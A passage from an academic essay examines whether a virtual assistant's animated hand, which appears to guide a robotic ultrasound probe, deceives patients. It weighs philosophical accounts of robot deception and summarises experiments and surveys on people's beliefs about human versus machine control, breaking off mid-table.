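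Danaher accepts that appearances can mislead. Painted eyes do not show that a robot can see. Better evidence would be that its gaze follows people around the room and that it can describe their clothes. Danaher looks for completeness, meaning that the robot does enough of the things that normally go with the ability it signals, and consistency, meaning that its other behaviour does not conflict with the signal. When a robot falls short, he would usually call its signals incomplete or inconsistent rather than deceptive.

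The argument relies on feelings being private, but we can test what moves a probe. An engineer can delete the virtual woman from the display and watch the probe follow the same path, or cut the power to the motors and watch it stop. These tests show that the motors, not her hand, move the probe.

Completeness and consistency are also poor tests if applied only to what the patient can see. In augmented reality, the patient can see the metal arm attached to the probe, which conflicts with the impression that the woman is moving it. In virtual reality, nothing the patient sees or feels conflicts with that impression, so the hand's behaviour is more consistent, even though the hand doesn't move the probe in either case.

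Danaher could fairly reply that we have to look beyond the headset. He says a signal is deceptive if it conflicts with other signals for which we acquire evidence, and the engineer's tests provide plenty of that evidence. But on this reading, ethical behaviourism doesn't excuse the hand. It might excuse the assistant's tone of concern, which is closer to the inner states he has in mind. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* notes that researchers are still divided over whether a robot's display of emotion is deceptive. Even here the assistant does poorly on completeness, since a human sonographer would notice a wince and she cannot. In their July paper, Song and colleagues suggest adding eye-tracking and measurements of heart rate, facial expression or voice, so that a later version could infer patients' emotions and report them to the physician. If that worked, her look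 of attention would be more accurate.

### Musiał's criticism

The philosopher Maciej Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher’s Approach to Superficial State Deception*, argues that behaviour cannot settle even the cases for which Danaher designed his theory. He imagines someone who shows every accepted sign of love but refuses to marry. One partner concludes that the love is fake and leaves. The next partner receives the same treatment and considers the love genuine, so the two must disagree about how to interpret the behaviour. Conversely, people in different cultures express the same love in very different ways.

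Musiał concludes that we should compare the best explanations of behaviour, not the behaviour itself. He builds on *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (Smids, 2020), which argued that the strongest version of Danaher's theory would rely on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the explanation that best accounts for the evidence. In Musiał's version, the evidence can include what the designers intended, what kind of thing the machine is and how people experience it. A robot's behaviour is as genuine as a human's if the best explanations of the two are roughly equivalent.

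The virtual hand clearly gives a false impression of moving the probe. It may follow the same path across the forearm as a sonographer's hand, but it doesn't push the probe. Software draws it wherever the probe happens to be. The designers intended this impression, as Song and colleagues describe the animation as "giving the impression that the robot is guided by the assistant".

Musiał admits that he offers no method for choosing between rival interpretations, which leaves room for a more innocent view of the hand. An engineer might treat it as a pointer to the probe's position, like a cursor on a screen, and as a pointer it is accurate. A patient can see it the same way if she has heard the nurse's explanation, but otherwise she can interpret it only from her lifelong experience of what hands do.

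### Whose purposes the hand serves

Danaher also proposes a question for every kind of robot deception, "whose motives do the robot's signals really serve?" Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* illustrates this question. Cyrano writes love letters for the handsome Christian to send to Roxane, who falls in love with a man who does not exist.

The assistant's signals may serve the patient by making her less nervous. They also serve the hospital and the manufacturer, who need patients to accept the robot. These purposes coincide if the patient wants the scan and only needs reassurance. They diverge if she would have asked for a human sonographer had she known that none was holding the probe, because the assistant's hand then helps get her to agree to something she would have refused. The operator watching her scan could have equally good intentions in both cases.

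Danaher's strongest criticism, that hidden state deception can be a betrayal, depends on the relationship. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between "thick" relationships, such as with family and friends, and "thin" ones, such as a purchase. A single forearm scan hardly creates a thick relationship with the assistant. But Song and colleagues propose that later versions should remember patients and mention their earlier visits to build rapport. The better this worked, the more a patient might feel betrayed on learning what the assistant had concealed. Danaher adds that some professional relationships, such as a lawyer's with a client, carry duties of loyalty even without friendship. A clinic's relationship with its patients seems to belong in this group, though he does not mention medicine in this passage.

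### Deception without an intention to deceive

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that deception does not require intention. On this view, the hand could deceive patients even if its developer meant only to comfort them. They define deception from the perspective of the person who ends up with a false belief. Some people with dementia come to believe that a toy doll is a real baby, try to feed it and even give up their own bed for it, though its makers intended only a toy. Animals also deceive without planning to. The viceroy butterfly is good to eat, but birds avoid it because its markings resemble those of a butterfly they know to be inedible.

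Sharkey and Sharkey are partly answering the philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who define deception much more narrowly. Sorell and Draper consider a robot's design deceptive only if its designers intentionally make people believe the robot is a real human or animal. They therefore see no deception in the use of Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people, because no one intends them to think it is alive. By that standard, the Munich assistant would deceive only a patient who took her for a living woman, and only if the designers had intended this. A patient who knew the figure was a program but thought it was steering the probe would not count as deceived. This definition seems too narrow for medicine, where a patient can be badly wrong about a procedure without mistaking a machine for a person.

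The Munich designers clearly intended to create the impression that the virtual assistant controls the robot, but it is less clear that they intended anyone to believe it. Someone who paints trees for a theatre set does not expect the audience to think they are real. *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a field study of robots with older adults, counts deception as intentional if the deceiver is aware that certain features will raise false expectations, so its test does not require guessing what the designers hoped. A clinic that put the headset on a new patient without explanation would probably meet this test, because anyone can foresee that seeing the assistant's hand on the probe will suggest to her that the assistant is moving it.

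Sharkey and Sharkey, however, judge deception by what the patient ends up believing. If she has had no explanation and thinks that the woman is steering, she is deceived, whatever the clinic intended, but not if she looks at the metal arm and works out the truth. The nurse's explanation should stop her thinking that the woman is steering, but she may still believe that the assistant will notice if she is in pain. Sharkey and Sharkey warn that people overestimate how much robots understand, so the nurse would also have to say that the program cannot see the patient's face.

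Sharkey and Sharkey treat whether a deception is wrong as a separate question, which they would decide by its likely effects on individuals and society. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, also starts from the effects on the person deceived, and calls for more attention to the long-term damage that deceptive robots could do to trust and cooperation between people.

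### Illusions that people know about

A patient who has heard the explanation may still find the hand comforting. The hand is then a knowing illusion, meaning that its appearance affects the patient even though they know it is not real. Stage magic is the familiar example, and *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) uses it to rethink deception as a whole.

Coeckelbergh starts from a 1993 article in which the software designer Bruce Tognazzini compared computer interfaces with magic tricks. In Tognazzini's view, a magician may pretend to have supernatural powers on stage but must not claim to have them outside the theatre. The audience can forget during the show that it is watching a trick, as long as everyone knows this before and afterwards. Coeckelbergh calls this an ethics of honesty, which requires designers both to create the illusion and to reveal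 it.

By this standard, the nurse's explanation makes the scan an honest show. The Munich trial is some evidence that the show can still work, because several volunteers said the hand increased their trust although it had probably not fooled them. Without an explanation, the comparison with a show fails, because a patient who goes to a clinic for a scan has no reason to think she is at a performance.

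Coeckelbergh finds the ethics of honesty attractive but wants to go further. He doubts that experience divides neatly into reality and illusion. Someone who crosses the road to catch a creature in *Pokémon Go*, a game that places imaginary creatures in real streets, has a single experience. Instead of deception, he would speak of a performance in which the designer, the user and the machine all take part. He would then judge whether the performance is a good one, with good consequences for the people involved. Since users help to create it, they share the responsibility, and designers should let them take part in different ways.

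This is a fair description of a patient who has had the explanation. She can play along, ignore the woman or perhaps ask the nurse to switch her off. It is much less convincing for a patient who hasn't had it, since she can hardly share responsibility for a performance she doesn't know is happening. Sharkey and Sharkey make a similar objection. They accept that an audience with some knowledge of robotics can enjoy the illusion while trying to work out the trick, but think this is less likely with naive audiences, young children or older people with cognitive impairments.

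The probe also poses a problem for the refusal to treat one account of events as more real than another. If the probe presses too hard, someone has to stop the motors, and holding back the virtual hand would be useless. Coeckelbergh could reply that he judges performances by their consequences, which would include an injury. He also insists that humans must remain responsible, because a machine that tries to act as if it were responsible can only react and cannot truly respond. But a patient needs to know which human is responsible, and she can't learn this from the performance alone.

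### People who know the truth and still respond

Sætra (2020), in *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI*, is more concerned about illusions that people know about. He distinguishes full deception, in which a person believes the machine is real, from partial deception, in which the person knows it is a machine but still responds to it emotionally and socially. People sometimes call this response a willing suspension of disbelief, but Sætra objects that it is often not willing, because people do not notice the effect.

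One of his examples is a robot in a Finnish library. Visitors became friendlier towards it after its makers added googly eyes, though presumably no visitor thought the eyes could see. He also cites an experiment in which a poster of a pair of eyes led people to behave more considerately. He disagrees with Danaher about superficial signals, which he considers deceptive because they misrepresent what the machine is.

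On Sætra's account, the nurse's explanation does not necessarily end the deception. If the patient relaxes because it feels as though someone is taking care of her, she is partially deceived, even if she could describe perfectly how the robot works. Sætra counts this as deception only if people treat the machine as a someone and not merely as a kind of doll. A patient who uses the hand only to see where the probe is would not be deceived at all.

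Sætra describes a real effect, but "deception" is a strained word for it when the patient believes nothing false. Many definitions of deception require a false belief. Sharkey and Sharkey quote the philosopher Thomas Carson, who defines it, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, so an attempt that fools nobody does not count. A person can cry at a film without misunderstanding anything. Sætra's concern about influence that people don't notice is more persuasive than his choice of word, because a patient who doesn't know how the hand affects her cannot allow for it when deciding how far to trust the scan.

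### The four levels proposed by Babel and colleagues

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) offers designers a scale of deception instead of a single definition. A machine's place on the scale depends on how its looks, words and behaviour present it, not on what people read into it. For example, the design of an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner does not deceive someone who gives it a name.

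| Level | What the machine claims | Example | When the framework would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing humanlike | A silent vacuum cleaner | No special justification needed |
| 1, transparent | A humanlike look or manner, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that says "I am just a robot" | As the standard for most uses |
| 2, implicit | Also that it acts on aims of its own, with no correction | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | Only for a strong reason, such as better learning |
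| 3, explicit | Also feelings or a lasting self | A machine that tells a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die" | Rarely, as when a life is at stake |

Babel and colleagues want users to consent at every level, through a conversation about aims, methods and risks rather than a clause in a user agreement. They still describe Level 1 as deception, though transparent.

If the nurse explains nothing and the assistant does not correct the impression she gives, the assistant is at Level 2, because she looks human, talks like a person and seems to be carrying out a task. If she told the patient, "I'm worried about you," she would move to Level 3. If only the nurse explains that the assistant is a program, the assistant does not drop to Level 1, because the scale classifies how the machine presents itself.

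The framework is unclear about how often she would have to do so. Babel and colleagues say that if a vacuum cleaner says "I love to vacuum!", one corrective sentence is enough to return it to Level 1, but they mention constant reminders for a human-shaped robot. A patient might find those tiresome, or even alarming, during a scan.

A more serious problem is that the reminders cover what the assistant is, not what it does. An assistant that says "I am only a program" has met the main requirement of Level 1, but a patient could reasonably conclude that the program is steering the robot, since programs do steer robots. In the February system this would be false, because the program could tell the robot when to begin but could not influence its path or pressure. The assistant could therefore be honest about being a program and still mislead the patient about whether it controlled the robot. In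 the July system, "I am pausing the robot for you" would usually be true, so changing what the assistant can do is another way to make a misleading signal more accurate.

### Where the accounts agree

The accounts agree most about the patient who has had no explanation and believes that the virtual woman is guiding the probe. Danaher's definition, Musiał's comparison of explanations and Sharkey and Sharkey's concern with false beliefs all imply that the hand deceives her. It also breaks Tognazzini's rule of honesty and falls at Level 2 or above on the scale of Babel and colleagues. Sætra would call it at least partial deception, since he reserves full deception for cases where people mistake the machine for a real person. Coeckelbergh would call it a bad performance rather than a deception, but he could object to it just as strongly. It would clearly not count as deception only under a definition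 as narrow as Sorell and Draper's, which leaves out most of the beliefs that matter to a patient.

These writers disagree about whether a patient who understands the explanation and is still comforted has been deceived. Sætra would call this partial deception, and Babel and colleagues would find some deception in any humanlike design. Tognazzini would find none, and neither would Sharkey and Sharkey unless the patient had some other false belief. Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "deception", since all of them could accept that she knows what is moving the probe, that the hand calms her and that she may not have chosen to be calmed.

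Part of the disagreement is factual, and an experiment could help settle it. The patient may know before the scan that the virtual woman does not control the probe, but forget this when the probe hurts. If she then pleads with the woman to let go instead of pressing the stop button, she is acting as if the hand were in control, whatever she would say if asked. Researchers could compare how quickly informed volunteers reach for the button when the virtual hand is on the probe and when it is in the woman's lap. If there were no difference, it would be reasonable to call the hand a harmless illusion that the patient knows about, at least for people like those volunteers. A patient with dementia might forget the explanation before the probe reached her wrist, and would then be in much the same position as if the nurse had said nothing.

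## Experiments that change what people are told about human control

The Munich trial could not separate the effect of the virtual hand from the effects of everything else that came with it. A cleaner test keeps the system the same and changes only what people believe about who controls it. Psychologists and roboticists have run many such tests, mostly using talking figures rather than machines that touch people.

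In these experiments, some people open up more to a machine when they think no human is involved, while others like it better when they think someone is. This probably depends largely on what they imagine that person is there to do.

### A virtual interviewer with or without a person behind it

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people would be more open with a virtual interviewer if they thought no human was listening. The interviewer, a woman on a screen, began with easy questions, such as where the person came from, then asked about symptoms, such as poor sleep, and finished on something cheerful. She nodded, smiled and offered sympathy.

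The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. They told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interview, and told the others that the figure was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and would choose the figure's responses. In both groups, a hidden operator chose the responses in some sessions and software chose them in the rest. The experiment therefore varied apparent and actual control separately.

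Afterwards, participants answered questionnaires about how much they had feared the interviewer's judgement, how favourably they had presented themselves and how easy the system was to use. The table gives the average scores, with higher numbers meaning more of each.

| Measure | Told it was automated | Told a person operated it | Software really operated it | A person really operated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
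| Fear of judgement | 16.54 | 18.61 | 17.95 | 17.19 |
| Flattering self-presentation | 56.29 | 59.76 | 58.38 | 57.68 |
| Ease of use | 72.46 | 68.54 | 67.16 | 73.85 |

People who thought the interviewer was automated reported less fear of judgement (p = 0.03) and less effort to make a good impression (p = 0.05). Whether a person actually operated the interviewer made no difference to either score. A human operator clearly improved ratings for ease of use (p = 0.003), probably because the software made more mistakes. Believing that there was a human operator lowered those ratings slightly, if at all (p = 0.075).

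These effects of belief are modest. Gratch and colleagues give an effect size of 0.75 for fear of judgement, which would be fairly large, but their averages and test statistic imply about 0.4. They also excluded 21 sessions because the hidden operator had found out what the participant had been told, and another 64 people, more than a quarter of those recruited, because they gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer. Leaving out those 64 makes sense in a study of belief, but the remaining groups may differ in ways that random assignment would have prevented. Their wrong answers also matter to clinics, because these people had just heard an explanation of who was in control and did not believe it.

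The questionnaires measured how willing people felt to disclose, not what they disclosed. A fuller version of the study appeared in a journal that August. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas’s Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company*, this version also drew on observation of the participants, and its title includes the claim that virtual humans "increase willingness to disclose".

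The experiment involved only conversation, and the imagined human was a stranger who might disapprove. One participant complained about the people listening in and said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." During a scan, a patient may instead imagine someone who would notice pain and lift the probe. A patient who didn't want that person to hear their answers about drinking might still be very glad of them while a machine is pressing on the neck, so the experiment is poor evidence that patients would prefer a robot with no human controlling it.

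It applies better to the conversation around the scan. A patient using the Munich group's July 2025 system might think she was confiding in a program and say something she would not have told the physician, who receives it immediately. The harmful mistake here would be believing that no human was involved.

### When belief in a person makes a figure more appealing

Other research on virtual humans has found some benefit from believing that a person is in control. Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and colleagues combined 20 virtual-reality studies with 911 participants, some of whom believed that a person controlled the figure they met and some that a computer did. Belief in a person increased social presence, the sense of being with somebody, by 0.65 standard deviations and improved opinions of the figure by 0.30. It had no detectable effect on how people behaved towards the figure.

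Felnhofer and colleagues suggest that who people think is in control affects their considered judgements but not their automatic behaviour. If so, a patient who wrongly assumes that a sonographer is speaking through the Munich assistant would probably find the assistant more present and likeable, but might not hold her own arm any stiller. A patient who knows that the assistant is a program might also respond to it automatically, much as the Munich volunteers seem to have done. However, the studies concern social encounters rather than medical touch, and they averaged fewer than 50 people each, so a small effect on behaviour could have gone unnoticed.

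Believing that a person was in control increased social presence more in neutral tasks than in unpleasant ones. A painless forearm scan is close to neutral, but a scan of an inflamed joint is not, so the benefit might shrink when a patient most needs comfort.

Averages can also hide differences in how people react. In *Interacting with a Human or a Humanoid Robot?*, by Yamaoka, Kanda and colleagues, volunteers heard either that a program ran a human-shaped robot or that a person operated it remotely, then exchanged glances and touches with it. Two-thirds felt they were dealing with the robot itself, and what they had heard made no difference to their enjoyment. The other third felt they were dealing with someone behind the robot, and they enjoyed the encounter more and stayed longer if they had heard that a program ran it.

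The touch in this experiment was friendly and mutual, so it had little in common with a medical examination. The researchers could not randomly assign how people felt about the robot, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a hidden person reassures everybody. Some patients may dislike the thought of an unseen stranger handling them through a machine.

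People can also come to sense an operator without anyone telling them there is one. *Physical embodiment can produce robot operator's pseudo presence* uses the term "pseudo presence" for the feeling of dealing with a remote operator when the robot is autonomous. Tanaka, Yamashita and colleagues found that this feeling depends on experience. Their volunteers talked with a robot that they believed a person was operating, and later with the same robot running by itself. If the two conversations differed noticeably in quality, the sense of an operator faded. If the program had secretly posed as the operator in the first conversation, it carried over into the second. *Teleoperated or autonomous?* presents a way to create this feeling as a design technique that costs almost nothing.

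These experiments were about conversation, but a clinic could accidentally produce the same effect with an ultrasound robot. Suppose patients have had several scans in which a remote sonographer moved the robot's arm, and the clinic then installs software that guides the arm by itself. Returning patients would have good reason to assume that the sonographer was still moving it, even if nobody said anything false or drew a virtual hand, and only an explicit announcement would correct them.

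### The same robot touch with a different explanation

*Robot-Touch Promotes Memory Sensitization* (2021) reports the experiment closest to a robotic scan. At a research institute in Kyoto, 30 young adults each sat facing a robot arm whose gripper was wrapped in soft fabric. The robot moved along the participant's left forearm to the hand and back, then between the shoulder and the elbow, and finally pushed the upper arm gently sideways. This took less than 90 seconds, and participants could turn the robot off with a switch within reach.

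Everyone went through the sequence twice, and the same program ran the robot both times. An assistant told them that the robot controlled itself in one trial and a human operator controlled it in the other, in random order. Participants then chose which trial had felt more natural, safer and more comfortable, and in which they could trust the robot's touch. About two-thirds of their answers favoured the trial with the supposed human operator. When the assistant casually asked on the way to the lift whether the trials had felt the same, most people said they had not.

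Belief alone can therefore change how people judge a robot moving along their arm, but it is harder to say by how much. Participants had to choose one trial or the other, even if they had noticed no difference. The choices were also worded as "when it was controlled by the robot" and "when it was controlled by a human", which reminded people of what they had been told as they answered. Some may have reported what they thought ought to be true. A third of the answers still favoured the trial in which the robot supposedly controlled itself.

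Comfort was an exception to the general pattern, as people tended to feel more comfortable in whichever trial came first, regardless of who they thought was in control. The article attributes this to growing sensitivity to the robot's touch. If that is right, telling patients that a human is operating the robot would do little to relieve discomfort that builds up during a long scan.

Half of the participants were told that the supposed operator was a woman, which made no reliable difference to their answers. The supposed operator also made no reliable difference to cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress (p = 0.64). The cortisol test was weak because participants gave saliva immediately after each short trial, and salivary cortisol usually takes at least 15 minutes to peak.

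The Kyoto experiment resembles a scan in the kind of contact and, roughly, the part of the body touched. However, it had no medical purpose, it didn't involve a probe pressing steadily through gel, and its participants were not ill or worried. The deception also differed from the one in Munich, because the Kyoto participants heard an outright falsehood about a living operator and saw no virtual figure. The result therefore suggests what might happen if patients believed that a remote sonographer was controlling the Munich assistant, but not how her hand affects patients who know that she is a program.

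People respond to a robot's apparent purpose as well as to its apparent operator. In *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013), a robotic nurse wiped the forearms of 56 students as each lay in a hospital bed. The movement was always the same, but the robot's words presented it either as cleaning or as comfort. Ten of the 28 students in the comfort group agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch them, compared with one of the 28 in the cleaning group. The comforting words ("Everything will be all right, you are doing well") didn't make students feel more reassured by the touch.

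A scan is more like the cleaning than the comforting, because the probe has to touch the patient for a reason anyone can understand. The experiment suggests that an assistant might do better to explain why the probe is pressing than to offer sympathy. But the robot pressed with less than half the force used in Munich, and most of the students were engineers, so patients could well react differently.

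Chen and colleagues also varied whether the robot spoke before or after touching a person's arm. To their surprise, people who heard the words first felt more agitated and were more inclined to wish that the robot had not touched them. The researchers suspect that the voice startled people, and that the sight of the robot's arm approaching was warning enough. The robot spoke for about seven seconds, just before contact, to people who did not know that it was going to touch them. The result is therefore not evidence against having a nurse explain the procedure several minutes earlier, with time for questions. The Munich group's own neck-scanning study, in which a talking robot asked permission to approach, supports telling patients beforehand.

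People who only imagine being touched by a robot may care less about who is in control. Nertinger, Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptance of Remote Assistive Robots*, introduced 166 visitors at two sites in Bavaria to GARMI, a human-shaped care robot. Visitors rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to let it perform various tasks. For arm exercises, the average was 4.23 if the robot acted autonomously and 4.22 if a doctor controlled it remotely. For listening to the chest with a stethoscope, the averages were 4.34 and 4.43 respectively, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

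The researchers had expected the doctor to make a clear difference. They suggest that visitors accepted both versions because the introduction presented GARMI as a robot that a person could operate. If so, knowing that a human can take over may reassure people almost as much as believing that one is steering. A clinic with a supervising operator can truthfully tell patients that someone can step in. Other research on stated preferences, such as *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, does find the public more open to partly autonomous machines than to fully autonomous ones.

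A real operator can also earn trust by doing the job better. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025), a robot passed objects to people who were making things. Average trust was 4.10 when a person operated the robot and 3.54 when it ran by itself, though people felt equally safe with both. The operator gradually adapted the handovers to each person's way of working, while the autonomous robot repeated the same routine. People were judging a difference in the robot's behaviour, which a virtual hand that only appears to control the robot would not produce. The robot did not touch anyone's body, but the point also applies to ultrasound scanning, where a good sonographer eases off when a patient flinches.

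### Labelling medical messages as the work of AI

Experiments on disclosure in health care have multiplied since 2025, and nearly all of them concern text. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,455 people to judge replies to patients' messages to their clinicians. People rated AI-written replies 0.30 points higher than human-written ones on a five-point satisfaction scale. Satisfaction was lower when the researchers disclosed an AI author than when they named a human one, but more than three-quarters of respondents were satisfied whoever the author was.

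*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports the same split in a survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40. Participants trusted health information more when AI had written it, regardless of the label, but they also trusted it more when it was labelled as human-written than when it was labelled as AI-written.

The penalty also appears when the words are identical. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* summarises nine studies by Rubin and colleagues with 6,282 participants. Participants found the same AI-written replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had sent them. The replies offered emotional support, so they resemble the Munich assistant's reassurance more closely than answers about test results would. Outside medicine, *Generative AI as Third Agent* cites research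 in which people judged a conversation partner less cooperative if they suspected AI was writing the replies.

Professionals show a similar bias. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians did about as well as chance at telling AI-written advice from an expert's, but they gave better ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns the labels would provide, because the clinicians were guessing and may have attributed advice to an expert because they already thought it was good.

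Together, these experiments make it likely that patients would find the assistant somewhat less warm if they were told she is a program. A clinic that judged the system only by satisfaction scores would therefore have a reason not to tell them. But the effect looks small where researchers have measured satisfaction directly, and it arises because the label corrects people's belief that they were getting a person's attention. In the Munich displays, many patients would already suspect that a computer-generated woman was a program, so telling them would have less effect.

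These results are harder to apply to a robot pressing on the body. A reader can put a message aside, reread it or ask someone else, while a patient has to decide from moment to moment whether to let the probe continue. A label on a message also identifies who wrote it, but what patients most often aren't told about a robotic scan is what moves the instrument. Learning that motors guide the probe along a path set by an operator might worry some patients and reassure others, especially those who had wondered how the virtual woman could see what she was doing.

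*Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a 2026 commentary on a review of the research on messages, points out that none of the reviewed studies measured trust directly. It recommends also measuring behaviour, such as whether patients follow advice or ask for confirmation. In a scan, the equivalents would be whether patients keep still, report pain and come back.

### Awake patients and physical procedures

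No experiment described here used a medical robot on awake patients and varied only who they believed was guiding it. Some studies have parts of that design.

*An empirical study on the psychological impact of medical AI on patients* includes a field experiment in the dental department of a large hospital. The researchers randomly assigned 160 patients to four groups, which differed in how heavily the surgery relied on AI and how openly staff explained the technology. The patients had local anaesthesia without sedation, so they were awake. The researchers measured their anxiety and satisfaction. The experiment shows that a clinic can randomly vary what awake patients learn about a physical procedure, with their consent.

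The study is a limited guide to the virtual hand. It varied how much AI was used and how openly, not who appeared to operate an instrument. The researchers excluded anyone who clearly preferred AI-assisted or conventional surgery, though disclosure would matter most to those patients. They also discarded the data from patients over 65, who had trouble understanding the questions. Many people who need ultrasound scans are older than that, and if they struggle with a questionnaire, they might also struggle with an explanation of the difference between apparent and actual control.

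Patients can accept a robot working in their mouths without a human figure presented as controlling it. In *First in-human intervention using a semi-automated robot for tooth restorative treatment*, a robot prepared a tooth for each of six volunteers under a dentist's supervision. All six reported no discomfort and said they felt better about the procedure than about comparable treatment they had had before. Such a small study, relying on memories of earlier treatment, can't establish much, but it makes it harder to argue that patients need to believe a person is controlling the robot.

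Having a scan may also build trust. *Development, Safety, and Patient Trust of Autonomous Robotic Medical Ultrasound Diagnostics*, from Duke University, tested a robot arm that scans blood vessels in the limbs. Its survey results suggested that a single autonomous scan could increase people's trust and sense of safety. In Kyoto, by contrast, people were less comfortable with the robot's touch the second time. The purpose of the touch may explain the difference, since a scan gives people a reason to accept the contact and a successful experience to remember. If trust grows after one uneventful scan, the case for an illusion is weaker after the first appointment.

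### Relying on the machine too much, and blaming it

Higher trust is good for patients only if the machine is trustworthy. A figure that seems attentive could lead people to put up with more pain, wait longer before stopping the arm or accept a poor scan. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) offers some evidence for this worry. People invited to touch a robot took more risks when it encouraged them to, and those who trusted the robot more also tended to take more risks. The study attributes people's strong bodily reactions to seeing the robot as a social being rather than to touching it.

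Here people touched the robot, and the risks they took had nothing to do with medicine. The link between trust and risk-taking is only a correlation, and bold people may trust robots more readily. But the Munich assistant is also a social figure who speaks encouragingly and seems to touch the patient. If she says that the scan is nearly finished, a patient might endure pressure they would have complained about if the machine were silent. A higher trust score would not distinguish that patient from one who was comfortable.

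There is even less evidence about blame. In the interviews by Gratch and colleagues, the automated interviewer made more mistakes, and people rated it as less usable whether or not they believed a person was operating it. This hints that believing a human was responsible neither excused the mistakes nor made them seem worse. But an awkward pause in a conversation is a small fault, and usability ratings don't measure blame.

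Neither the Kyoto nor the nursing experiment had the robot do something wrong, such as pressing too hard or ignoring a request to stop. It is therefore unknown whether a patient hurt during a scan would blame the virtual woman, the operator who set the path, the manufacturer or herself for not reaching the button. The virtual hand could plausibly lead her to blame the figure rather than the people who can be held accountable. If she believed that a real sonographer was controlling the figure, she might complain about someone who was never there, and the clinic would have to explain the system to her after the injury.

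## Surveys of what people accept and want to know

Experiments can show that people react differently when they think a person is controlling a machine, but researchers have to ask people whether they would object to a clinic misleading them into thinking so. The surveys so far concern robots that lie, AI in medical care and examinations by machine. None of the surveys described here asked about a virtual hand that seems to hold an instrument, so they apply to the Munich display only by analogy.

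### Three stories about deceptive robots

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary people distinguish Danaher's three kinds of robot deception. They recruited 498 people online, and each read one short story.

In the story about external state deception, a robot cares for Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. When Maria asks when her husband will be home, the robot says he will be home soon, although he died about three years ago. In the story about superficial state deception, a robot in a home goods shop helps a worker called Anita carry a couch and complains that it will be "feeling really sore tomorrow". The robot has no feelings, but Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to help instead. In the story about hidden state deception, Alex rents a holiday house where a cleaning robot secretly films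 while Alex is there.

Participants rated their approval of the robot's behaviour from −100 to +100 and its deceptiveness from 0 to 100. They also answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether it was deceptive at all.

| Story | Average approval | Average deceptiveness | Called it deceptive | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot lies to Maria | +22.7 | 62.4 | 55% | 22% |
| Shop robot feigns soreness | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% | 23% |
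| Cleaning robot secretly films | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% | 20% |

People found the lie to Maria and the feigned soreness about equally deceptive, yet average approval differed by 62 points. Evidently, people could consider a robot deceptive without condemning it. Opinions about Maria's robot also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59.4, so many people probably disapproved of it despite the mildly positive average.

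Rosero and colleagues expected more people to be unsure about the shop robot, since researchers disagree about such displays of feeling, but they found no such difference. More than half of the readers called the feigned soreness deceptive, although Danaher thinks this kind of signal usually isn't.

When the researchers asked how people would justify what the robot did, 64 of those who read about Maria cited preventing harm, 34 cited sparing her feelings, and ten said that nothing justified the lie. For the secret filming, 38 people suggested security or checking the quality of the cleaning, while 58 rejected any justification. In the shop story, 44 people said that the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues, and 38 rejected any justification. Bonding is the closest of these reasons to the Munich designers' aim of making patients more willing to accept a robot. Many readers recognised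 that reason, but on average they still disapproved of what the robot did.

The researchers also asked whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. After reading about the filming, roughly 80% named someone, and 111 people named the owner or manager of the house. For each of the other two stories, at least three-quarters named nobody else. Some of these people had remarked that the robot was only following its programming, but did not call its programmers deceptive. Perhaps people call someone else deceptive mainly when that person obviously stands to gain. The question was only about deception, so the answers do not show whom people would hold responsible for an injury.

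The study is a seriously flawed guide to the virtual hand because the kind of deception varied along with the setting, the stakes and who benefited. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge that each kind appeared in only one story. Maria's robot spares a woman who cannot retain the truth. The story also rules out the obvious alternatives, because she will ask again if the robot ignores her and her doctor cannot help every time. The filming invades Alex's privacy, and the feigned soreness leaves another worker carrying a couch. People might approve of a robot that pretended to be tired so that a patient would rest, even though that would also be superficial state deception.

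None of the stories involved a false impression of human control. Since the virtual hand could fit any of Danaher's three kinds, one could use the averages to predict anything from mild approval to strong disapproval. The hand's comforting purpose most resembles that of the lie to Maria, but most ultrasound patients can understand and remember the truth, and a nurse could explain it before the scan.

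### Risk and the age of the person deceived

In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Cruz, Chen and colleagues from Pennsylvania State University and the Georgia Institute of Technology looked more closely at deception meant to help the person deceived. They ran three online surveys of American adults in early 2023, with 246 usable responses. The possible deceiver was a person in the first survey and a robot in the other two. The third survey added videos of every situation except a swimming lesson, which the researchers considered too dangerous to stage with a child.

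The table shows the percentage of answers that accepted deception.

| Situation | Person, text | Robot, text | Robot, with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely encouraging a 70-year-old who is learning to sort pills | 24% | 14% | 23% |
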